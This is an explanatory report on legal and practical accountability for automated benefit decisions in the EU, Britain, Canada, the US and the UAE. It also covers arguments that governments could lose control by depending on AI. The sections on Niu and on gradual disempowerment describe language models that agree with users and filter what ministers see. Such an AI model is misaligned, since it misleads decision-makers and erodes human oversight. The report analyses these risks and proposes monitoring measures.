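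An agency can keep records, give reasons or publish an impact assessment without doing the other two. It could keep a perfect log, send an applicant a letter that says only "You do not qualify", and never tell the public that it uses the software. It could send a clear explanation that an official had written from memory, which the applicant would understand but nobody could verify. Or it could publish a long description of its rules engine but delete the wage figures the engine had used.

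They also serve different people. Maria needs the explanation to decide whether to appeal, while the tribunal needs the log to check whether the explanation is true. A journalist or a welfare charity needs the register to discover that a system exists and ask about its error rate.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) suggests that an agency that can't explain every output could instead publish stable principles about what the system will and won't do, send short letters with reasons when a decision has serious consequences, and give people a predictable way to ask for a second look. Abiri wants people to be able to accept the decisions as legitimate, which accuracy alone does not guarantee. These substitutes are useful, but Maria would learn from published principles only how the agency treats overtime, not that it had counted hers twice.

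### What European courts have decided

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. Government agencies usually need a law of this kind. Article 22 applies to any automated processing, so it covers rules engines as well as AI.

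A person was involved in Maria's refusal but spent three minutes on it and didn't see the evidence. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that such token involvement does not exempt a decision from Article 22.

When one organisation produces a score and another acts on it, the first may also be making a decision under EU law. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (case C-634/21). If SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, the woman would have had little protection, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

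This reasoning could matter a lot to governments, because if officials cut benefits whenever a model produces a high score, a court might treat the score as the decision even though an official signs the letter. The reasoning would help Maria less, since her score only sent her file to a reviewer and the refusal was based on the income rule.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit company had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be.

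For Maria, an explanation of that kind could read: "We would have approved your claim if your wages for the three months had been €180 lower." The letter she received gave only the average. If it had also listed the monthly figures, she could have compared each one with her payslips and found the extra €300 in December.

Spain's Supreme Court went further in September 2025, in a case about public access to information. It ordered the government to hand over the source code of BOSCO, a program used to decide who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, had asked for the code because it believed that BOSCO wrongly rejected some eligible people. The government had refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts had agreed.

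BOSCO is a rules engine, so programmers can check its code against the law. The ruling would be less useful for a predictive model, whose behaviour depends on weights learned from data. Code also can't reveal a mistake in one person's data, so Maria could read every line of the rules engine that refused her without learning about the duplicated payment.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026.

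| Duty for high-risk systems such as benefit assessment | Start date |
|---|---|
| The system records events automatically, and the agency keeps the logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| Trained people with authority to override the system oversee it | 2 December 2027 |
| The agency tells people that it is using the system to help decide about them | 2 December 2027 |
| The agency assesses the effects on fundamental rights before first use | 2 December 2027 |
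| The agency explains an individual decision to a person who asks | 2 August 2026 |

If a public authority is already using a system when the high-risk rules start, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly before then. An agency that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before most of these duties apply.

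Six months is also a short time to keep a log. British asylum appeals take roughly 60 weeks, and an EU agency facing similar delays could lawfully delete its logs before the hearing unless another law required it to keep them longer. Agencies should keep the record of a decision at least until the deadline for challenging it has passed.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* reproduces the Act's right to an explanation. People can ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that an official makes on the basis of an AI system's output. It is not clear how much it is worth before December 2027, because it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that define high-risk systems are among those that the EU postponed.

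The right may not help Maria. The Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and its introductory text excludes software that only follows rules written by people. On that reading, the Act would cover the model that scored her but not the rules engine that refused her. The boundary is unclear, though, because the 2026 regulation lists "expert systems", a traditional kind of rule-based AI, among AI technologies.

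The required impact assessment has to describe who the system will affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and what the agency will do if something goes wrong. The 2026 regulation lets agencies reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessments they already write. This saves work, but a data protection assessment may include little about harms such as a family being unable to pay its rent because of a wrong refusal.

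### Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain has loosened the rule on automated decisions that it inherited from the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most kinds of significant decision automatically if they tell the people affected, let them comment on and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. These safeguards mostly rely on the person to object. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

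British public law may require more. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* summarises an opinion by three barristers on the two language-model tools that asylum caseworkers use. They conclude that fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants about the tools and show them the AI-generated summaries. An asylum seeker is well placed to notice a mistake in a summary of their own interview. The barristers also point out that the department has published no assessment of the tools' effects on equality. The Open Rights Group commissioned the opinion, which is not a court ruling.

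The point about timing also applies to other decisions. If the agency had shown Maria the monthly wage figures before it decided, she might have corrected them in March instead of winning an appeal in June.

Canada's federal government relies more on assessing systems in advance. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses a system to make or support administrative decisions. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels. The software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones.

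Good answers about safeguards can lower a system's level. Suppose a system scores 55% of the maximum for risk, which puts it at the third level. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, the system's risk score is cut by 15%. The system then falls to the second level, where no official has to take part in its decisions. Rewarding safeguards is sensible, but the score depends on what the department writes about them, and the lower level could remove the official who would have noticed if the safeguards failed.

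In the United States, the White House budget office replaced its memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, M-24-10, with M-25-21 in April 2025. M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in some circumstances. The memorandum does not bind the states, which process claims for food benefits and many other programmes.

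### Whether the documents help

A register can help people only if agencies fill it in. British departments publish descriptions of their tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records had appeared by January. Central government plainly uses more than 33 tools, though this count alone is not enough to work out what share of them the register covered.

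In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, and that about 5% of these were in the national register. Many of the systems were experiments, and the law did not yet require agencies to register them, so the register may have covered a larger share of the systems that affected people.

Canada has a similar gap. A research project led by Joanna Redden of Western University listed about 300 automated tools across the federal government in 2024, when departments had published fewer than 20 impact assessments. Most of the difference may be lawful, because the directive covers only tools that help make administrative decisions and exempts systems from before April 2020. But a citizen who read only the published assessments would have had a very incomplete picture of these tools.

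A complete register could still be uninformative. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) tested one entry in detail. The entry covers Avola, a rules engine that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to assess welfare claims and that the city's register labels high risk. The researchers worked with eight people from the city administration, the municipal ombudsman and civil society organisations. In workshops, six of them marked what was missing from a map of the system drawn largely from the register. The researchers then used a method from safety engineering to work out how the safeguards could fail.

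The analysis started from possible harms, such as a wrongful refusal of benefits, and worked back to the events that could cause them. In one scenario, a database contains outdated information about a claimant, the caseworker trusts Avola because it "implements the law", and the claimant loses a benefit. In another, staff answer each complaint separately, so nobody notices that many have the same cause or asks the developer to fix it.

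The register entry did not contain enough information to rule out either scenario. It emphasised that caseworkers make the final decision, but did not specify how much time they had or what happened if they disagreed with Avola. It confirmed that the city had completed two impact assessments, one on data protection and one on fundamental rights, but gave no findings, dates or authors. One ombudsman employee said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

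De Troya and colleagues also obtained the full fundamental rights assessment, which most readers of the register would have to request under freedom of information law. They found no evidence in it that Avola had violated anyone's rights. But where the form asked how the city measured errors, the answer was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it", although an agency can't know that without counting them.

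The study covered one tool and had eight participants, none of whom took part as a claimant. The problems in its scenarios are hypothetical. Still, an entry that leaves an ombudsman's staff with basic questions will probably leave claimants with more. Auditors in Rotterdam had similarly concluded that it was unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform.

Registers may do more good inside government. Research by Nieuwenhuizen, cited by De Troya and colleagues, found that having to fill in a register can make organisations take stock of their algorithms and check the risks. An official who has to answer a question about error rates may realise that nobody has measured them. That effect depends on someone rejecting bad answers. In the Avola case, one city employee said staff lacked the time or expertise to do the assessment well.

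The AI Act should improve matters a little, because public authorities will have to summarise their impact assessment's findings when they register a high-risk system. That is more than the bare confirmation in the Avola entry. However, entries about policing, migration and asylum will go into a non-public part of the database. The 2026 regulation also shortened the entries for systems that a developer considers exempt from the high-risk rules. The developer must still say which exemption applies but no longer has to summarise the grounds for it, although regulators can ask for the full reasoning.

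### What to disclose, and to whom

Agencies often resist disclosure because it might help people cheat. Publishing exact thresholds does carry that risk. If an agency announces that it checks every claim for rent above €1,200, a tenant and landlord who are inventing a rent will choose €1,190. They would learn much less from a statement that the model uses rent, household size and recent changes in income, and that 40% of its flags are wrong. That information would still be very useful to a welfare charity.

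Secrecy also has legal limits. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data about residents and look for possible benefit and tax fraud. It kept the risk model secret so that people couldn't adapt their behaviour. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because neither the people affected nor the court could check how the system worked. The court did not require the government to publish every detail of the model.

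An agency can publish a model's purpose, data sources, test results and error rates for different groups, while showing the exact thresholds only to auditors and courts. It can publish the thresholds once it has replaced the model. It should also check some claims at random, since even a cheat who knows every detail of the model can't avoid those checks.

Privacy can justify withholding logs from the public, but not from the person they concern. Maria's record contains her wages and her employer's mistakes, and a leaked database of such records would harm many people. Her record also effectively identifies an official, who might face harassment. Maria could see the facts and reasons in her own file, the tribunal could see who the reviewer was, and the agency could log everyone who opened the record.

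Privacy can also conflict with testing for bias, which requires data on characteristics such as ethnicity. The 2026 regulation allows a wider range of organisations to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if the processing is strictly necessary, other data would not be sufficient, and they delete the data afterwards. It does not oblige these organisations to look for bias.

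Trade secrets are a weaker reason for secrecy when a government makes the decision, because citizens can't take their claim elsewhere. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how software had calculated a rent subsidy because an outside company owned the software. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice suggested a compromise that protects companies from competitors without letting them judge their own claims to secrecy. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

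An agency can avoid much of this conflict if its contract requires the supplier to keep old versions of the software, give auditors access and let the agency explain individual decisions. The agency has more bargaining power before it buys the software than after thousands of claims depend on it.

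## Arguments about losing control of a whole administration

An agency that depends on one company's software may still have the legal right to cancel the contract, but it can hardly use that right if doing so would halt thousands of claims the next day. Some writers argue that a whole government could end up in this position. Ministers would still sign decisions and parliaments would still pass laws, but neither could easily change what the administration did from day to day. On this view, control could be lost even if no single system failed as badly as Robodebt did.

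### The argument in five premises

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Agencies adopt models to save time.
2. Governments then cut staff, or let caseloads grow, until the saved time is gone.
3. The remaining officials lose the knowledge they would need to check the models' outputs.
4. Leaders come to choose among options that software has selected and summarised.
5. Going back to manual work becomes too slow and expensive to be a realistic choice.

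If all five are true, leaders keep the formal power to decide but have little practical ability to do anything except carry on.

Good evidence supports the first premise. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an official inventory in which American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Some of these tools may not save time, but expecting a tool to save time is enough for an agency to adopt it.

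Evidence for the second claim is weaker. The American government has been cutting staff while adopting AI, as Caputo points out, but it made the cuts under presidential orders to shrink the government. The overlap doesn't show that time saved by AI led to the cuts.

The third is mostly conjecture. The nearest evidence is that newer workers at a child abuse hotline followed its risk scores more closely than senior colleagues did, but this doesn't prove that the newer workers were less able to check the scores. A proper test would track the same officials over several years to see how well they decide without a model.

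Part of the fourth is already true, because some governments use AI to prepare papers for their leaders. It is much less clear whether this changes what the leaders decide.

The fifth is also conjecture, but arithmetic shows how it could come true. A benefits office that decides 20,000 claims a month might once have had 400 officials, each deciding 50, and now have a model and 100 officials. If the minister switched the model off, those officials could decide only 5,000 claims a month, and the queue would grow by 15,000 each month. If it took six months to hire and train 300 more people, 90,000 claims would be waiting by then. Even if all 400 officials then worked 10% faster than before, they would need 45 months to clear the queue. A minister who learned that the model got 5% of claims wrong, or 1,000 a month, might reasonably leave it on.

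The office could avoid much of this by keeping more staff, or by going back to an older version of the software instead of to paper. So the fifth premise depends partly on choices the office makes years before anything goes wrong.

### Emperors and their secretaries

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, relies mainly on the fourth premise. Niu distinguishes the right to decide from the capacity to process the information that decisions require, and argues that Chinese emperors often kept the right but lost the capacity to the people who handled their paperwork.

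In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister, but no emperor could deal with every report alone, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could approve the draft or write his own reply. Approving a draft was much quicker than working through the whole matter himself, so the drafts largely became the decisions. Under the earlier Tang dynasty, the eunuchs who carried documents gained power by deciding which ones the emperor saw first. For example, if news of a famine reached him after he had approved a military campaign, it couldn't affect that decision.

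Niu sees similar risks in language models. Rejecting a fluent draft takes an official much more work than accepting it. Search software picks the documents that a model summarizes, and the official usually doesn't see which ones the software left out. Models trained on human approval also tend to agree with the user. A minister who asks for evidence that a policy works may therefore get only supporting evidence.

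Niu's historical cases show that people who control paperwork can gain power without any change in the law. Niu chose the cases to illustrate this point, so they don't show how often it happens.

Niu also looked for signs of the problem in 80 yearly observations from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. If highly digitised administrations deal with failures before the public hears of them, a country should have fewer publicly recorded AI failures as it moves more services online. For each country and year, Niu checked whether a public database listed any AI incident. A rise of 0.1 in a United Nations index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident the following year.

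The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about one. Niu found no clear link between online services and the number of incidents per million people, and accepts that the data can't rule out the more benign explanation that digitised states are safer. The database also includes failures by private companies, which government paperwork would do little to hide.

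Niu cites Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair as examples of harm that built up quietly in highly digitised states. But Robodebt's errors became public early and the government ignored the warnings, so making failures more visible would not have been enough.

### A state that needs its citizens less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because of elections, but perhaps even more because states need people. A government needs workers to tax, officials to run its offices, and police and soldiers to follow orders, and all of these people can refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the taxable income, citizens would lose this influence even if they kept all their legal rights.

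Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI anyway, because it is cheaper and they fear falling behind other countries. In a milder version of their scenario, services improve and crime falls. Politicians still vote on laws, but rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. In the extreme version, the state no longer has a reason to meet people's basic needs.

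Their main comparison is with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. The analogy is reasonable, but such income doesn't have the same effect everywhere. Norway has remained a strong democracy through decades of oil wealth, probably because its institutions were already strong. Their data concern the economy and don't measure control in any actual administration. For example, roughly 60% of American GDP has gone to workers for over a century, which shows how much the present system depends on human labour but not that the share will fall.

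Niu mainly worries that leaders will lose control to the systems that advise them, while Kulveit and colleagues worry more that citizens will lose influence over the state. AI could increase a ruler's control while reducing everyone else's, because software doesn't demand bribes, form factions or refuse orders on moral grounds.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has a more ambitious plan for agentic AI than almost any other country. Hereditary rulers lead its government, so the risk to citizens' influence differs from the risk in a democracy. However, its leaders could still lose control in Niu's sense.

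In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors and services would move to agentic AI within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him as saying the move was for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government would assess ministers and agency heads partly on how quickly they adopted agentic AI.

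A minister judged on speed has a reason to adopt a model before anyone has tested it properly, and to keep quiet if it disappoints. There is no evidence that a minister has done either, and the plan promises a phased rollout with continuous checks on its impact. Still, this incentive makes the first premise more likely to be true, whether or not the models save time.

The targets could also leave less time for human review. According to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026), the minister in charge, Mohammad Al Gergawi, wanted 80,000 federal employees to have the productive capacity of 800,000. If each official became responsible for ten times as many cases, a case that used to get 50 minutes of attention would get five. Polish job counsellors had about five minutes per case, and they rarely overrode their software.

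#### Changing descriptions of the plan

Officials later put more emphasis on people. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* quotes Al Gergawi as saying that agentic AI "does not replace people". Aletihad reported that a workshop for federal officials in August adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables". The strategy the Cabinet approved in November aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" in half of government operations, according to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM.

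This could be a change of plan or only of wording, but it affects what counts as success. If software drafted summaries for officials in half of all services, the government could say it had met the November target without letting software make any decisions on its own. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, the finance executive Mohamed Roushdy says 50% is achievable if it includes services where AI only assists. He thinks concerns about trust and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

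Another November target is to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%, but WAM's report gives no starting point. An office that is right in 80% of cases can't become 90% more accurate. It could cut its errors by 90%, from 20% of cases to 2%, but outsiders could confirm this only if it published both error rates.

#### What is running so far

Much of the federal programme has been preparation. The government did launch four agents in May, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support, and The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes them mostly as helping staff. Al Gergawi said his own ministry was using about 140 AI assistants. But according to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026), the programme's first phase consisted of building skills,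 surveying services and setting priorities, and in September the ministries' own projects were still to come. Khaleej Times' *UAE ministry explores Agentic AI to streamline financial services* (2026) reports that later that month the finance ministry was still working out where agentic AI could be useful.

WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) lists services that are mostly run by individual emirates. Abu Dhabi automatically renews certain licences and medical appointments. In July, Ajman used an agent to renew a trade licence for the first time. Dubai's electricity and water authority says 16 of its 21 services are now autonomous. These examples show that the technology can handle routine transactions, but they are weak evidence about the federal target or about decisions that people are likely to dispute.

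The federal industry ministry has published the most specific results. It reports in WAM's *Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology harnesses agentic AI* (2026) that some transactions now take five minutes instead of five days, and that staff save about 14,600 hours a year, roughly the work of eight full-time employees. The ministry also merged 15 services and cut the fields customers fill in from 275 to zero, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from AI. Its figures don't include errors, appeals or overrides.

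The UAE is also using AI to advise and brief its leaders. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reported that an AI system would advise the Cabinet from January 2026. In September 2026 the Cabinet approved an "AI Advisor" with 32 specialised advisors, according to the technology site tbreak (2026). That month, Abu Dhabi's Executive Council first used AI to analyse and summarise proposals before a meeting. These cases fit the first part of Niu's argument, that software prepares what leaders read. To test the rest, someone would have to compare the summaries with the original proposals and find out whether any omission changed a decision.

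### Could AI make the state easier to control?

The emperors in Niu's account lost control to people, not computers. Ministers already depend on officials who choose what they see, and it is hard to test what those officials leave out. A minister can't ask a senior adviser the same question a thousand times with one fact changed each time, but can have somebody do this with a model. Officials' reasons are often lost when they retire, but an agency can log which documents a model used and rerun old cases after changing a rule.

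Caputo makes the most developed case that AI could help outsiders check the state. Modern government needs experts, but judges, legislators and the public struggle to follow what the experts do. During deliberations in a famous case about air pollution rules, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Legal procedures meant to keep agencies accountable have added to the confusion. The American government recently took three years to revise one limit on fine particles in the air, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page introduction to the rule.

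AI could make it much cheaper to search such a record, find the assumptions that matter and test them. Caputo proposes three legal changes to make this work when agencies use AI themselves:

- Agencies would keep a file on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
- An update that effectively changed the rule a system applies would require a new legal process.
- Courts would give more weight to an agency's decision if the agency had audited its AI to set standards, instead of deferring to its expertise.

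One audit could support thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight might grow more slowly than the number of cases. But Caputo is describing what could happen if governments use AI well, not measuring what has happened. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people may need yet more AI to review an AI system's decisions. An imperfect checker can still find real errors, but the court's model should not have the same blind spots as the agency's.

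Governments have also switched systems off, as Poland did with its jobseeker profiling and Rotterdam and Amsterdam did with their welfare models. These cases are evidence against the idea that adoption can't be reversed. However, all three systems sorted people for help or investigation, and staff could continue the rest of their work without them. Software that did nearly all the work of a service would be harder to withdraw.

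A government can depend on software without losing control of policy. Computers have decided Dutch student grants since 1986, yet the Dutch parliament abolished the basic grant for new students in 2015 and brought it back in 2023. Neither change required ministers to be able to calculate the grants by hand. Policy is easier to control with a rules engine than it would be with a language model.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out the ways people resist. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People have resisted in Australia, where Robodebt's victims went to court and legislators are now trying to give aged care assessors the power to override their software. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect it to weaken as companies that profit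 from AI gain political influence. Neither side has shown how strong these opposing forces are.

### Signs that control is weakening

The two views lead to different predictions, which governments could check.

| What to measure | If control is weakening | If control is holding |
|---|---|---|
| How well staff handle a sample of cases without the model | They get slower and make more mistakes each year | Their speed and accuracy stay about the same |
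| Overrides | They fall while the model makes as many errors as before | They fall only because the model makes fewer errors |
| Time to reverse a faulty rule | It grows | It stays short |
| Complaints | They fall while random checks find as many errors | They fall along with the errors |

For the first test, an agency could have staff handle a random 1% of cases from the original documents every year. Poor results would not prove that the agency had lost control, because it might have another way to keep the service going. It should therefore also test whether it can return to an earlier version of the software or move to another supplier. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the UAE has announced 17 partners for its shared AI platform. Having several suppliers would help only if ministries could move a service from one to another.

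A trend in override rates, like a single rate, means little without independent checks of how many errors the model makes. For example, correct overrides might fall from 300 to 100 per 10,000 cases. If the model's errors fall from 400 to 120 over the same period, the share that reviewers catch rises from 75% to 83%. If the model still makes 400 errors, that share falls to 25%.

The time taken to reverse a faulty rule should be measured from the first credible warning until the agency has corrected every affected case. If changing the code takes an afternoon but the whole process takes two years, the delay probably comes from officials who don't understand the problem, lack the authority to act or don't want to. Agencies should compare this time with how long they took to correct similar mistakes before they used the software.

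The comparison in the last row would help with the problem in Niu's data, because random checks don't depend on anyone complaining.

Leaders could also test their own briefings. Niu suggests logging each document that a search found but left out, and why. A cabinet office could also give one group of officials a model's summary and another the full papers, then compare their recommendations. These checks take time, so a minister judged on speed has little reason to order them unless they also count in the assessment.
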